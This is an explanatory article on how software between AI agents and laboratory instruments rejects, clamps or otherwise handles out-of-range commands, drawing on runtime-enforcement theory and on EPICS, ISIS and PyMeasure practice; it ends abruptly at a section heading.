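# Rejecting or clamping out-of-bounds instrument commands in AI-directed laboratories

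## How an AI's request reaches a laboratory instrument

In an AI-directed laboratory, software chooses the experiments and sends the commands that make the instruments carry them out. The software might set the temperature of a reactor, the flow of a pump or the position of a robot arm, and the laboratory permits only a certain range for each setting. The software sometimes requests a value outside that range. A program between the AI and the instrument can then refuse the command or run the nearest permitted value instead, with or without reporting the substitution.

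An AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues, according to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). King defines a "self-driving laboratory" as a system that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain. An AI that only searches the literature or writes analysis code doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't control any equipment. King lists the newer systems' ability to connect scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions" among their dangers. The possible accidents range from near-misses to catastrophic failures, according to *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article on the field's safety.

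### Who issues the commands

Commands in an AI-directed laboratory can come from people, scripts, optimisers or agents. A script is a list of steps that a person wrote beforehand. An optimiser is an algorithm that uses the settings and results of earlier experiments to choose the settings for the next one. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that chooses and issues commands to pursue a goal someone has stated in words.

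One campaign can involve both a language-model agent that launches the experiments and an optimiser that supplies most of the numbers. In a project that *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes, a team told an agent to optimise the accuracy of a liquid handler, a robot that draws up and dispenses small volumes, in 60 trials. The agent assembled the campaign from workflows already on the platform, with six adjustable parameters that included air gaps, delay times and the speeds of drawing up and dispensing. Ax, a software package for Bayesian optimisation, then guided the choice of settings by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the next trial.

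The software in front of the instrument may treat all these callers alike. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes commands through one interface from any agent, script, scheduler or person able to use a terminal. A single rule for out-of-range values then has to work for callers that use the reply very differently. For example, a person at the bench can see the display stop at 120, while an optimiser has only the number in its table.

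In 2026 several groups reported agents operating real equipment, in some cases for hours without a message from anyone. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected an agent in Toronto to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by their mass. The agent chose the order of the measurements, submitted 28 samples (24 from small dye-making reactions and four from controls) and interpreted the results. It submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results during one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes in which no researcher sent it a message.

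Over the campaign, the Toronto agent made 465 tool calls (structured instructions from the model to software). Automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of them because of duplicate requests, a busy instrument, a full queue or a missing permission. Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when another session held the instrument, the agent resubmitted its samples one at a time. These cases are good evidence that an agent can cope with refusal, but they don't show how it would respond if the software altered a number in its request.

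The volume of commands is growing too. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports on a collaboration in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, designed experiments for the automated laboratory of the company Ginkgo Bioworks. In two months, the system went through more than 36,000 reaction compositions and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark. At some 600 compositions a day, a person could not compare each request with what the robots dispensed. The article also says that when the team gave the model new reagents, it tried to include as many as it could. A search for better recipes will often approach the limits of the equipment, so an out-of-bounds request doesn't necessarily mean the agent is broken. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is testing a common driver format, the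 Model Hardware Standard, with laboratories and equipment makers, so more instruments will soon be open to requests from AI agents.

### From request to readback

An agent may, for example, have to heat a stirred reactor from 25 °C to 80 °C. The language model produces a short structured message with a function name, such as "set temperature", and the value 80. That value is the request, which is the value or set of values that an agent, optimiser or person asks an instrument to use.

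The request goes to a safety filter, software that checks each request before it reaches the hardware and decides what happens to it. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes one on a real test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air of the kind some industrial rooms need. The agents could change settings only through code that checked every command in a fixed order. The code checked whether the setting was on the list for that run, then whether the value was within the permitted range, and then whether a person had recently made a change. Finally, it applied rules on absolute limits, step size, total change per hour and waiting time between changes. If the command passed, the code wrote the value to the plant's controller and read it back. It recorded every command as accepted or refused. With this filter in place, the agents brought the controlled quantity into its target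 band in 12 of 14 live runs.

After the filter, the command goes to the driver, a program that translates a general instruction such as "set temperature" into the codes that a particular instrument accepts. The instrument stores 80 °C as its setpoint, the current target value. The language model usually has no part in what follows. A controller in the instrument repeatedly compares the setpoint with a thermometer reading and raises or lowers the heating until the two agree.

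The readback is the value that the instrument reports or a sensor measures. A minute after the command, the reactor's setpoint is 80 °C and its readback is perhaps 31 °C. The readback later reaches the setpoint, but it can then rise above it if the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling removes it. Limiting the setpoint therefore does not by itself limit the temperature of the mixture.

The agent also receives a reply, which is easy to mistake for a readback of the instrument's state. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an agent write recipes for a sputtering system, a machine that builds up films a few nanometres thick in a vacuum chamber. In their system, every command that changes something returns as soon as the control software accepts it, so a successful return does not show what effect the command had.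 In one case, the software accepted a command whose arguments had the wrong form for the device, then discarded it without logging anything, and the caller treated a power supply as on when it was still off. Penkov and colleagues conclude that the caller must follow each command with a second call to read the device's state.

### Where the limits come from

Each setting has a lowest and highest permitted value, and a request outside these limits is out of bounds. Many limits protect equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on motor travel, velocity and acceleration, sample exposure, and the rate at which commands may arrive for the X-ray beamlines of the Advanced Photon Source, a large research facility near Chicago. For wet laboratories, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated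 Laboratories* (2026) lists container volume, clearance between moving parts and maximum agitation speed, which the software tests on a simulated copy of the laboratory before a run.

Other limits apply only to a single experiment. In Toronto, a researcher approved the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of samples before the agent could start. About 20 minutes later, the researcher raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. Because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, the new figure was entered directly in the campaign record. A request can therefore be out of bounds and then become acceptable soon afterwards, which matters when someone later tries to work out why an instrument did what it did.

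There is a compact mathematical way to write all this. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, collects the temperatures, pressures, positions and other variables of the laboratory in a state *x* and defines the permitted region as

C = { *x* : c₁(*x*) ≤ 0, c₂(*x*) ≤ 0, …, cₘ(*x*) ≤ 0 }

where each function c stands for one requirement. For a reactor with a ceiling of 120 °C, one such function is c(*x*) = T − 120, where T is the temperature. At 80 °C it gives −40 and the condition holds; at 150 °C it gives +30 and the condition fails. A function may also involve several variables at once, so that a value within its own limits can still be unsafe in combination with another. *Safe-SDL* uses the phrase "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the fact that a command can be perfectly well formed and physically dangerous. "Set temperature, 150" is as grammatical as "set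 temperature, 80", and only a check on the value separates them.

Opinions differ on what should check an AI's commands. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes language-model agents that regulated the temperature of two small heaters by choosing the heater power themselves, a job the instrument's controller normally does. A "validation agent" tested whether each power lay within a range such as 0 to 0.3 watts, and invalid values went to another agent to be redone. Du and colleagues would put the limit in the instrument's firmware or the control system, or failing that in ordinary deterministic code, because a model may misread or misapply a safety instruction. They therefore argue that a facility should treat an agent as a fallible operator. They add that a request outside the permitted envelope should "fail closed" before it reaches the hardware, which in effect favours refusing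 it.

### A reactor, a limit of 120 °C and a request for 150 °C

A stirred reactor has a temperature limit of 120 °C, and a pump adds reagent to it. The agent sends a single request to set the temperature to 150 °C and add the reagent over one hour. The filter compares 150 °C with the limit and classifies the request as out of bounds.

If the filter rejects a command, no new setpoint reaches the reactor, the pump does not start, and the agent receives an error. The agent must then choose another action or ask a person.

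Suppose instead that the filter writes 120 °C as the setpoint and returns "OK". Replacing an out-of-bounds value with the limit it crossed is called clamping, and a clamp is silent if the requester gets an ordinary success reply. The reactor warms to 120 °C and the pump delivers its reagent over the hour. No alarm sounds, because nothing in the apparatus has failed.

| | The filter refuses | The filter clamps silently |
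|---|---|---|
| Request | 150 °C, reagent over one hour | 150 °C, reagent over one hour |
| Temperature setpoint afterwards | Unchanged | 120 °C |
| Temperature readback | No change from this request | Rises to about 120 °C |
| Reagent | Stays in the pump | Enters over one hour |
| Reply to the agent | Error | "OK" |

Silent clamping is attractive because it keeps the setpoint within its limit and lets an overnight campaign produce a result instead of stopping over one bad number. An agent can detect the change by reading the temperature afterwards and comparing it with its request, but not from the reply alone.

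Despite these advantages, clamping faces three objections, which the evidence may or may not support. First, running a reactor at 120 °C with a dosing time that the agent chose for 150 °C may be a different experiment from the one requested, and sometimes a more dangerous one. Second, a laboratory may falsify its record if it files a run at 120 °C as a successful request for 150 °C. Third, the reply "OK" may mislead the agent or optimiser that chose the command, so that it plans its next experiment around a temperature the reactor never reached.

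## What a safety filter can do with a command outside its limits

A safety filter produces three things for each command: an action on the instrument, a reply to the caller and a log entry. In symbols,

F(*r*, *x*) = (*a*, *m*, *ℓ*)

where *r* is the request, *x* is the current state of the laboratory, *a* is the action (which may be nothing), *m* is the reply and *ℓ* is the log entry. The formula includes the state because a request that is acceptable now may be unacceptable later, for example once a vessel is full. Each objection to silent clamping concerns a different output. Running the wrong experiment is a fault in *a*, a false record is a fault in *ℓ*, and a misled agent is the result of a fault in *m*. A filter can get one of these right and another wrong.

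Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a working filter at Duke University in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. An agent there writes whole programs for an experiment on trapped ions. The filter runs each program on simulated hardware and compares every frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for each device. It blocks the whole program if any value is outside its limits. It also blocks a program that uses a device with no listed limits, and refers that case to a person. It records every decision in a log that can be added to but not changed. The filter checks only numbers and timing, not whether the experiment makes sense.

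### The possible responses

Suppose the reactor with the 120 °C limit also has a lower limit of 20 °C, and its setpoint is 80 °C when the request for 150 °C arrives.

| Response | What the filter does | Setpoint afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sends nothing | 80 °C |
| Clamp | Sends the limit that the value crossed | 120 °C |
| Project | Sends the nearest permitted request, taking all settings together | 120 °C, if temperature is the only setting |
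| Round | Sends the nearest value the instrument can store | 150 °C |
| Limit the rate of change | Moves the setpoint in steps, here 10 °C per minute | 90 °C after one minute, 150 °C after seven |
| Substitute a preset | Sends a value fixed in advance | 25 °C, for example |
| Halt | Stops accepting commands, and may also shut down the apparatus | 80 °C, or the shutdown value |
| Ask a person | Sends nothing until someone answers | 80 °C in the meantime |

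Rounding and rate limits appear in the table because they also change what the caller asked for, but neither enforces a maximum.

A rejection covers the whole request. If the filter rejected the 150 °C command but let the pump start, reagent would enter a reactor at 80 °C, an experiment nobody requested. Accepting part of a request therefore changes it. The Duke filter avoids this by blocking the whole program. If an agent sends the temperature and pump commands separately, the filter can still let the pump start, because the pump command is within its own limits.

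For a setting with lower limit *L* and upper limit *U*, clamping is

clamp(*r*) = min(max(*r*, *L*), *U*)

With limits of 20 and 120, a request for 150 becomes 120, a request for 5 becomes 20, and a request for 80 stays at 80. Some faulty inputs have no nearest limit, such as "not a number", the special value software uses for the result of an invalid calculation. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so a check written as "refuse if above 120" lets it through.

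Projection treats the request as a single point with one coordinate for each setting. If *P*(*x*) is the set of requests permitted in the current state, then

proj(*r*) = the *q* in *P*(*x*) for which ‖*q* − *r*‖ is smallest

where ‖*q* − *r*‖ is the distance between the two points. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use an equivalent formula, with ordinary straight-line distance, for controllers that learn by trial and error. When each setting has its own independent limits, projection by this distance gives the same answer as clamping.

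Clamping and projection differ when settings are safe only in certain combinations. Suppose the reactor allows up to 120 °C and up to 10 mL of reagent per minute, but also requires the temperature plus ten times the flow to stay at or below 150. A request for 120 °C and 5 mL per minute is within both individual limits, so clamping leaves it unchanged, even though the combined figure is 170. Projection changes the request to the nearest safe combination, about 119.8 °C and 3.0 mL per minute. Nearly all of the correction is to the flow, but different units would divide it differently.

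A command outside the limits may have more than one nearest permitted point. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set, which guarantees a single nearest point. A stirrer that must avoid speeds between 500 and 700 revolutions per minute because of vibration violates this assumption, and a request for 600 is equally close to 500 and 700. If no command is permitted in the current state, projection cannot produce one and the filter needs another response.

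Rounding applies to values inside the limits as well as outside them. An instrument that rounds temperatures to the nearest 0.5 °C stores 80.3 as 80.5, and the error is never more than half a step, whereas a clamp can change a value by any amount. If a value is clamped and then rounded, it can still end up over the limit. With a limit of 119.8 °C, clamping gives 119.8 and rounding then gives 120.0. The filter should therefore check the value that the instrument will store.

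A rate limit delays the requested value, but the setpoint eventually reaches it if the filter keeps sending steps. If the filter sends only one step, the caller gets 90 °C, much like a clamp with a moving limit. A filter can also refuse a command that exceeds a maximum step size, as the filter at the South Korean dry-air plant did.

Unlike a clamp, a preset substitute ignores the size of the request. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the substitute as a function of the state alone, so requests for 121 °C and 1500 °C are replaced in the same way in the same state. The substitute may be a randomly chosen safe action, the output of a failsafe controller, or an action supplied by a person.

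Asking a person to approve a command delays the decision. Ren and colleagues describe agents that draft a protocol and wait for approval before a command heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up a sample. The instrument keeps its old setpoint during the wait, and conditions may have changed by the time the person answers. Stored approvals can also become outdated. The Duke filter stores its approval of each program that passes its check, and that approval doesn't expire. If the operator later tightens a limit, a program that breaks the new limit could still run unless the operator cancels its approval by hand.

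### Silent and notified responses

A safety filter can refuse or alter a command outside its limits. In either case, it can report that it did so or return the same reply as for a command it carried out in full.

| | Ordinary success reply (silent) | Reply states what happened (notified) |
|---|---|---|
| Request refused | Setpoint stays at 80 °C; "OK" | Setpoint stays at 80 °C; "Refused: 150 is above the limit of 120" |
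| Request clamped | Setpoint becomes 120 °C; "OK" | Setpoint becomes 120 °C; "Requested 150, applied 120" |

Software for agents often rejects a command and notifies the agent. In *EAA* (2026), a system in which agents run microscopes and other instruments for studying materials, a motor position outside its range raises an error, which the agent reads and uses to revise its command. The sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues, by contrast, silently rejected a badly formed command.

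Computer scientists have also studied silent rejection as a deliberate technique. Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi, in *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement* (2009), use the word "feigning" for blocking an action in a way that the program can't detect. In their example, a program must send out a variable's value immediately after increasing it. The program starts with the variable at 4, adds 1, and sends the value if it is greater than 4, which obeys the rule. A monitor that checks one step at a time can't yet determine whether a send will follow, so it withholds the increase and lets the program continue. The variable is still 4, so the test fails and the program never sends anything. The monitor has blocked a valid sequence because the program's later steps depended on the increase. An agent that adds reagent after a silently refused request for heat would likewise be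 relying on a step that never took place.

Some replies are borderline. Suppose the instrument always answers a command with its new setpoint, and it answers the request for 150 with "OK, 120". The reply includes the actual setpoint, but it has the same form as a reply to an unaltered request, so a caller that checks only for "OK" will miss the change. It counts as silent because it doesn't state that anything changed. Logging is separate from the reply, so a filter can reply "OK" and still record both values for the operator, or notify the agent and record nothing.

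### Cases that test the definitions

Rejecting a command leaves the previous setpoint in force, so rejection is only as safe as that setpoint. Suppose the reactor is at its setpoint of 110 °C, the reaction is giving off more and more heat, and the agent requests 10 °C, below the lower limit of 20 °C. Rejecting the command would leave the setpoint at 110 °C, whereas clamping it would change the setpoint to 20 °C and start the cooling.

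Doing nothing can mean sending zero or keeping the last command. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers usually count "taking no action" as an action, most often one with every value at zero. If a controller commands heater power directly, zero power lets the reactor cool, while leaving the last command in force keeps heating it. Some control loops need a new value at every clock tick. For these, *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) defines a monitor that can't block, delay or suppress anything and must produce exactly one output for each input. Such a filter can't reject a command without sending some value in its place, even if that value is the previous one.

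Clamping also discards information about the request. If an agent drops the decimal point from 150.0 °C and requests 1500 °C, a reactor limited to 120 °C goes to 120 °C, just as it would if the agent had requested 150 °C. Projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call "action aliasing", so the result doesn't show how far outside the limits the request was. The two requests should be treated differently, because 150 °C may be a reasonable attempt to explore, while 1500 °C is almost certainly a mistake.

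The nearest permitted value can be far from the intended one. If an agent sends 1500 °C instead of 150 °C and the upper limit is 200 °C, a clamp would run the reactor at 200 °C, even though the intended temperature was within the limit. An agent that confuses kelvin with degrees Celsius might request 300 when it wants about 27 °C. With a limit of 120 °C, a clamp would make the reactor 93 degrees hotter than intended. Clamping preserves the caller's intention only when the requested number is a good guide to it. Rejecting the command and notifying the caller doesn't depend on that, but the caller still has to find the mistake.

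### Soundness, transparency and the choice of response

The theory of runtime enforcement studies monitors that watch a program and intervene before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proves that a monitor that works by stopping the program just before a forbidden step can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of such a rule must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can repair it. "The setpoint never exceeds 120 °C" is a safety property, but "every experiment eventually finishes" is not, because an unfinished experiment might still finish.

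Blocking commands cannot enforce every safety property, because time keeps passing after the commands stop. For example, a laboratory might require that a mixture spend no more than 30 minutes above 100 °C. If the mixture is already hot, refusing further commands won't enforce this limit. The filter would have to start the cooling itself.

Schneider remarks that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from stopping the program. That is true for the temperature limit, since setpoints of 80 °C and 120 °C are both within it, but not for the experiment, because the rule doesn't cover what the caller wanted to learn. Schneider also discusses telling the program about the forbidden step so that it can choose another, which is in effect a notified rejection. Giving monitors this option doesn't change which rules they can enforce. Requiring them to use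 it would let them enforce fewer rules, because some rules leave no acceptable way to continue.

Later researchers, including Jay Ligatti and colleagues, gave monitors more ways to intervene. *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) reviews this work. A truncation monitor can only end the run. A suppression monitor can also drop a single step and let the rest continue, and an insertion monitor can add steps. The most powerful type, the edit monitor or "edit automaton", can do all of these. In these terms, halting is truncation, rejecting one command is suppression, and clamping is an edit, because the filter drops "set 150" and inserts "set 120".

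In this literature, a monitor enforces a rule correctly if it is sound, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a sequence of commands that already obeys the rule passes through with its meaning unchanged. Rejecting and clamping both meet these requirements for a limit of 120 °C, because neither lets a request for 150 °C through or changes a request for 80 °C.

Soundness and transparency therefore don't determine whether rejecting or clamping is better. Bielova and Massacci (2012) point out that these requirements don't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change to a bad execution from one that drops all of it. Taleb and colleagues add that, under the classic definition, the monitor may replace an invalid sequence with any valid one, however unrelated. For example, a filter that replaced every out-of-bounds temperature request with 37 °C, a valid setting,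 would meet both requirements.

Taleb and colleagues propose generating the corrections that a monitor can make, removing those that break the rule, and choosing the best of the rest by a user-defined score. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) takes transparency to mean the minimum necessary intervention.

Whether clamping or rejecting is the "minimum" option depends on the measure. Clamping is closer in degrees, since 120 °C is 30 degrees from the requested 150 °C and the unchanged setpoint of 80 °C is 70 degrees away. Rejecting is better if the measure is the number of commands run that nobody requested, because clamping runs one and rejecting runs none. Degrees are a sensible measure if the caller wants the reactor as hot as possible. If the caller wants to know what happens at 150 °C, counting unrequested commands makes more sense, because a run at 120 °C doesn't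 answer the question. Either preference can be stated exactly in the theory, but someone who knows the purpose of the experiment has to supply it.

Most of these models also leave out the result that a command returns. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) develops a model in which every action returns a result, as a function call does in ordinary software. In slides on the same approach, Ligatti and Reddy describe a monitor that can change both the actions going to the system and the results coming back. In one example, the monitor intercepts a shutdown command, asks for confirmation, and passes the command on only after an "OK". In another, it removes hidden files from a directory listing before the program receives the listing.

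If the model includes replies, the rule can require them to be accurate. A laboratory could permit the sequence "request 150, set 120, instrument confirms, reply 'applied 120 instead of 150'" and forbid the same sequence ending in a plain "OK". A silent clamp would then violate the rule even though the temperature never left its limits.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has its own names for these responses. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 works on methods with hard safety guarantees and sorted the methods by how they change the controller's actions. "Action replacement" swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, as substituting a preset does. "Action projection" uses the nearest safe action, as clamping does. "Action masking" prevents the controller from choosing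 an unsafe action.

Masking limits what the agent can request, while replacement and projection change a command after the agent has requested it. For a language-model agent, a mask might be a menu of permitted temperatures that stops at 120 °C. The Duke laboratory restricts its most hazardous equipment both before and after a request. Its filter rejects any program that operates the high-voltage line or valve of a gas doser. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has no connection to the agent, so the agent can't request it.

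Masking a continuous quantity is harder than shortening a menu. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the controller's full range into the safe one:

*ã* = (*a* − *A*min) × (*S*max − *S*min) / (*A*max − *A*min) + *S*min

where *A*min and *A*max are the ends of the full range, *S*min and *S*max are the ends of the safe range, and both ranges have the same centre. With a full range of −30 to 170 °C and a safe range of 20 to 120 °C, a choice of 150 becomes 110. A choice of 80 becomes 75, although 80 was already safe. A controller that learns only from rewards can adapt to the squeezed scale, but a chemist or a language model that writes "80" means 80 degrees. For them, a squeezed scale would be worse than a clamp, which at least leaves permitted values alone.

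A mask must also be updated when the limits change. When the researcher in Toronto raised the injection limit during the campaign, a menu drawn up at the start would have kept the old maximum. If a limit goes down instead, an outdated menu still includes values that are now forbidden, and a filter behind it has to catch them.

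## How existing instrument software treats out-of-range values

Laboratory programmers debated clamping and rejection long before AI agents sent commands to instruments. They did so in April 2002, for example, on the mailing list of EPICS (Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), which many particle accelerators, telescopes and X-ray sources use to run their equipment. EPICS keeps each setting in a "record", which holds a current value and the rules for processing new ones. An analogue output record sends a number to a device such as a power supply. If whoever sets up the record gives it two "drive limits", it clamps any number outside them.

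### The proposal to add a "Reject" mode

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, clamping caused trouble for people who typed values into a control screen. Kasemir (2002), in *AO Record*, gave the example of a setting with limits of 0 and 10 and a current value of 0.5. A user who wants 0.6 but types 60 sends the setting to 10, a change of 9.5 instead of 0.1. Kasemir thought it might be better to stay at 0.5 and let the user try again, and proposed an option with two choices. "Clamp" would remain the default, so that existing installations behaved as before, and "Reject" would restore the previous value. The change took only a few lines of code.

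A colleague had suggested limiting how fast the value could change. Kasemir agreed that this would make the jump less abrupt but thought it would confuse users, who would see the value move slowly towards the end of its range after a typing error.

Mooney (2002), who worked on beamline controls at the Advanced Photon Source, argued that rejection should be the default but saw a problem with it. If a record's upper limit is 9.996 and the screen shows one decimal place, the limit appears as 10.0. If a user enters 10.0, the record ignores a value that looks permitted. Mooney expected that, without an explanation, the user would restart the equipment and claim that EPICS had crashed. Clamping would have changed the request by 0.004, which would rarely matter. An AI agent could have the same problem if an error message rounded the limit to 10.0, because the agent would then request 10.0 and be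 refused again. A filter that rejects values should therefore report its limits as precisely as it checks them.

The main objection to rejecting out-of-range values came from Franksen (2002), at the BESSY synchrotron in Berlin. If a record has limits of 0 and 100 and a current value of 5, a user can enter 10, 20, 99 or 100 and get exactly that value, but entering 101 leaves the record at 5. Franksen found this jump in behaviour more confusing than helpful if the user wasn't told what was wrong, and argued that a rejection must put the record into an alarm state. The objection is to unexplained rejection, since a message such as "101 is above the limit of 100" would remove the confusion.

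Kasemir explained in a revised proposal that clamping could also confuse users. EPICS sends screens an update only when a value changes. If a record is already at its upper limit of 10 and a user enters 17, the record clamps 17 to 10, so its value doesn't change and EPICS sends no update. Some screens then went on showing 17, a setpoint the record had never held, until the user moved to another field. Franksen wanted the record to notify its clients whenever it clamped or rejected a value, because both were significant events.

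The developers also discussed where the check belonged. A control screen can catch typing errors, but another computer or a command-line tool can write to the record without going through the screen. Franksen would never trust the screen to protect the hardware, and wanted the computer that drives the hardware to enforce the limits. Likewise, a check in an AI agent's own software can prevent wasted requests, but it can't protect the instrument from commands sent from elsewhere.

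### Typed values and calculated values

Dalesio (2002) pointed out that a value can be out of range for different reasons, which a laboratory may want to handle differently. Dalesio's example was a PID controller, which calculates an output such as heater power. If the output is beyond what the hardware can deliver, Dalesio might want to clamp it at the limit. If the measurement used in the calculation is bad, the system should perhaps go to a safe state instead.

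A heater controller may calculate 130 percent power because a vessel is still cold. Full power is then the right response, since the vessel needs as much heat as the heater can supply and the controller will recalculate a moment later. But if the thermometer has come loose and reads 0 °C, the controller may calculate the same 130 percent, and full power could overheat the vessel. A filter that receives only the requested power can't distinguish these cases.

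Rivers (2002) had encountered a need for both rejecting and clamping in practice. The EPICS motor record, which moves motorised stages and similar equipment, already rejected any move past its limits and set a flag that control screens could show. Rivers generally preferred this, because an invalid request was probably an operator's mistake. A week earlier, however, Rivers had changed the program for a monochromator, a device that selects a single X-ray wavelength, to clamp any motor position it calculated beyond the limit, so that the motor moved to the limit instead.

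The examples from Kasemir, Dalesio and Rivers suggest, as a rule of thumb, rejecting out-of-range numbers that people type and clamping those that a working control program calculates. A language-model agent fits neither group well. It can drop a decimal point or confuse units as a person does, but its number may also come from a sound calculation. Unlike a heater controller, it rarely recalculates within a second, so a clamped value can stay in force for a whole experiment.

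### Which "previous value" a rejection restores

The EPICS developers found complications with rejecting a value, although it looks simpler than clamping. In Kasemir's code, a rejected request returned the record to its last output. Luedeke (2002), of the Swiss Light Source, noticed that this goes wrong while a record is moving gradually to a new value. Suppose a temperature setpoint is climbing from 20 to 80 °C and has reached 50 when someone requests 150. Returning to the last output would stop the climb at 50, which nobody had chosen. Luedeke thought the record should instead continue to 80, the last value it had accepted.

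The motor record had a related fault. According to the change log in *LVIO bug fix*, if a user entered a target beyond the motor's limit during a move, the record correctly rejected it but still showed the motor as moving after it had reached the original target. A program waiting for the motor to finish could have waited indefinitely. Rejecting a command therefore requires leaving both the setpoint and the status of the earlier command intact.

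Dalesio also considered two ways for the record to handle a rejected number, but didn't choose between them. The record could keep displaying the number, with an alarm, until someone entered a new one. Or it could restore the old value and raise the alarm once, which would lose the rejected number. A system that returns a separate error message avoids the choice, because the message can include the rejected number while the record keeps the old value.

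### What the EPICS record does now

Kasemir withdrew the proposal after Franksen objected. Luedeke quotes the withdrawal, in which Kasemir asked whether anyone had time to work on the alternatives and suggested that laboratories that needed a "Reject" mode add their own modified copy of the record. Several participants on the list wanted rejection in at least some cases but disagreed about how to build it, and the list had not decided that clamping was better.

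The analogue output record still clamps values outside its limits. When a user asked for an easy way to make it ignore them instead, Andrew Johnson (2015), an EPICS developer, offered a workaround that Franksen had also favoured. The user sets an alarm at the drive limit, gives it the severity "invalid", and configures the record not to send invalid values to the hardware. Johnson described this as about the only possibility within the record itself.

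As a side effect, the workaround makes the highest permitted value unavailable. The record clamps a value before it checks for alarms, so with a limit of 100, requests for 100 and 101 both reach the alarm check as 100, and blocking 101 also blocks 100.

Lange (2024) reminded another EPICS user that the drive limits clip the value a record writes, whereas a separate pair of limits only controls how screens display it. If someone set only the display limits, the screen would show a sensible range but the record would not clip values outside it. According to the manual for EPICS version 7.0.8, the record overwrites the requested value with the clipped one. A program can therefore detect a clamp by reading the field back, but it can't recover the original value from there.

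Jamroz (2025) revised the manual to make a further condition explicit. The record enforces the limits only if the upper limit is greater than the lower one, and otherwise ignores both. An engineer who enters 120 as the lower limit and 20 as the upper one would therefore switch off the protection. Where an agent chooses the values, someone should test the limits after setting them.

### Why the ISIS facility chose to clamp

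ISIS, a neutron and muon source in England, made a deliberate choice to clamp. Its control software uses EPICS, and in July 2019 five members of its computing team discussed what to do when a device has a fixed range for a setpoint. The team's *Decision Log* ranks three options:

1. Clamp the value with the EPICS drive limits.
2. Send the value unchanged and let the device ignore it if it is out of range.
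3. Add another record that intercepts the value, logs an error and sends the clamped value.

The team wanted to store the device's range in EPICS without the complication of another record. Clamping was also similar to how SECI, the facility's older control program, behaved, and the stored range would let the software check a user's command against it in future. The guidance for developers, *PV with a limited range*, also justifies clamping by saying that setting the largest possible value "will allow scripts to do the best possible".

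This is a reasonable aim at a facility where scripts run unattended. Suppose a script measures a sample at 100, 200 and 310 K, and the cryostat that holds the sample can't go above 300 K. With clamping, the last measurement takes place at 300 K and may still be useful. If the device ignores the request, the script measures at 200 K a second time, which adds almost no new information.

However, the first two options, clamping bad values and ignoring them, are both silent. The list doesn't include an error message that would let the script stop or choose another temperature. The third option would have logged each clamp, and the team ranked it last because of the extra record, not because anyone thought the log useless. The decision is good evidence that silent clamping can be better than silent rejection for unattended scripts, but it has little bearing on whether either is better than a refusal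 with an explanation.

The ISIS decision also covers only ranges that the device itself sets. If a cryostat can't exceed 300 K whatever the software does, clamping mainly keeps the stored setpoint realistic. The guidance doesn't address limits with a different purpose, such as one that a chemist sets because a mixture decomposes at 120 °C.

### Python libraries that offer both

Many laboratories control their instruments from Python, and whoever writes a driver often decides what happens to an out-of-range value. PyMeasure, a library of such drivers, provides "validators", small functions that check a value before the driver sends it. PyMeasure's *Validator functions* lists several kinds, which handle the same out-of-range value in very different ways.

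| Validator | Permitted values | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict range | 20 to 120 | 150 | An error; nothing is sent |
| Truncated range | 20 to 120 | 150 | 120 |
| Truncated set | 1, 10 or 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Modular range | 0 to 360 | 370 | 10 |

The truncated set rounds a request up to the next permitted value, so 11 becomes 100 even though 10 is much closer. This is sensible for a voltmeter's measuring range, because a range that is too small can't display the reading, but it could be dangerous for a heater or a pump.

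The modular range wraps a value around, as a clock does. This is correct for an angle, since 370 degrees and 10 degrees are the same direction. If it were applied by mistake to a reactor with a limit of 120 °C, it would turn a request for 150 °C into 30 °C.

PyMeasure's documentation now warns that the truncated validators change values without informing the user. It recommends using the strict validators by default, and truncating only where the developer wants silent clipping and the setting's description mentions it. Driver developers don't have to follow this advice, so the behaviour can still differ between two instruments, or between two settings of one instrument. An agent that has seen one PyMeasure driver raise errors for out-of-range values can't assume that another will.

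Other libraries do not let the driver set how out-of-range values are handled. Under its *Safety* rules, alicatlib, a library for gas flow controllers, raises an error before sending anything if a setpoint is outside the device's full range. It reads that range once, at the start of a session. It also refuses potentially damaging operations, such as a factory reset, unless the caller explicitly confirms them.

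### How communication standards report the change

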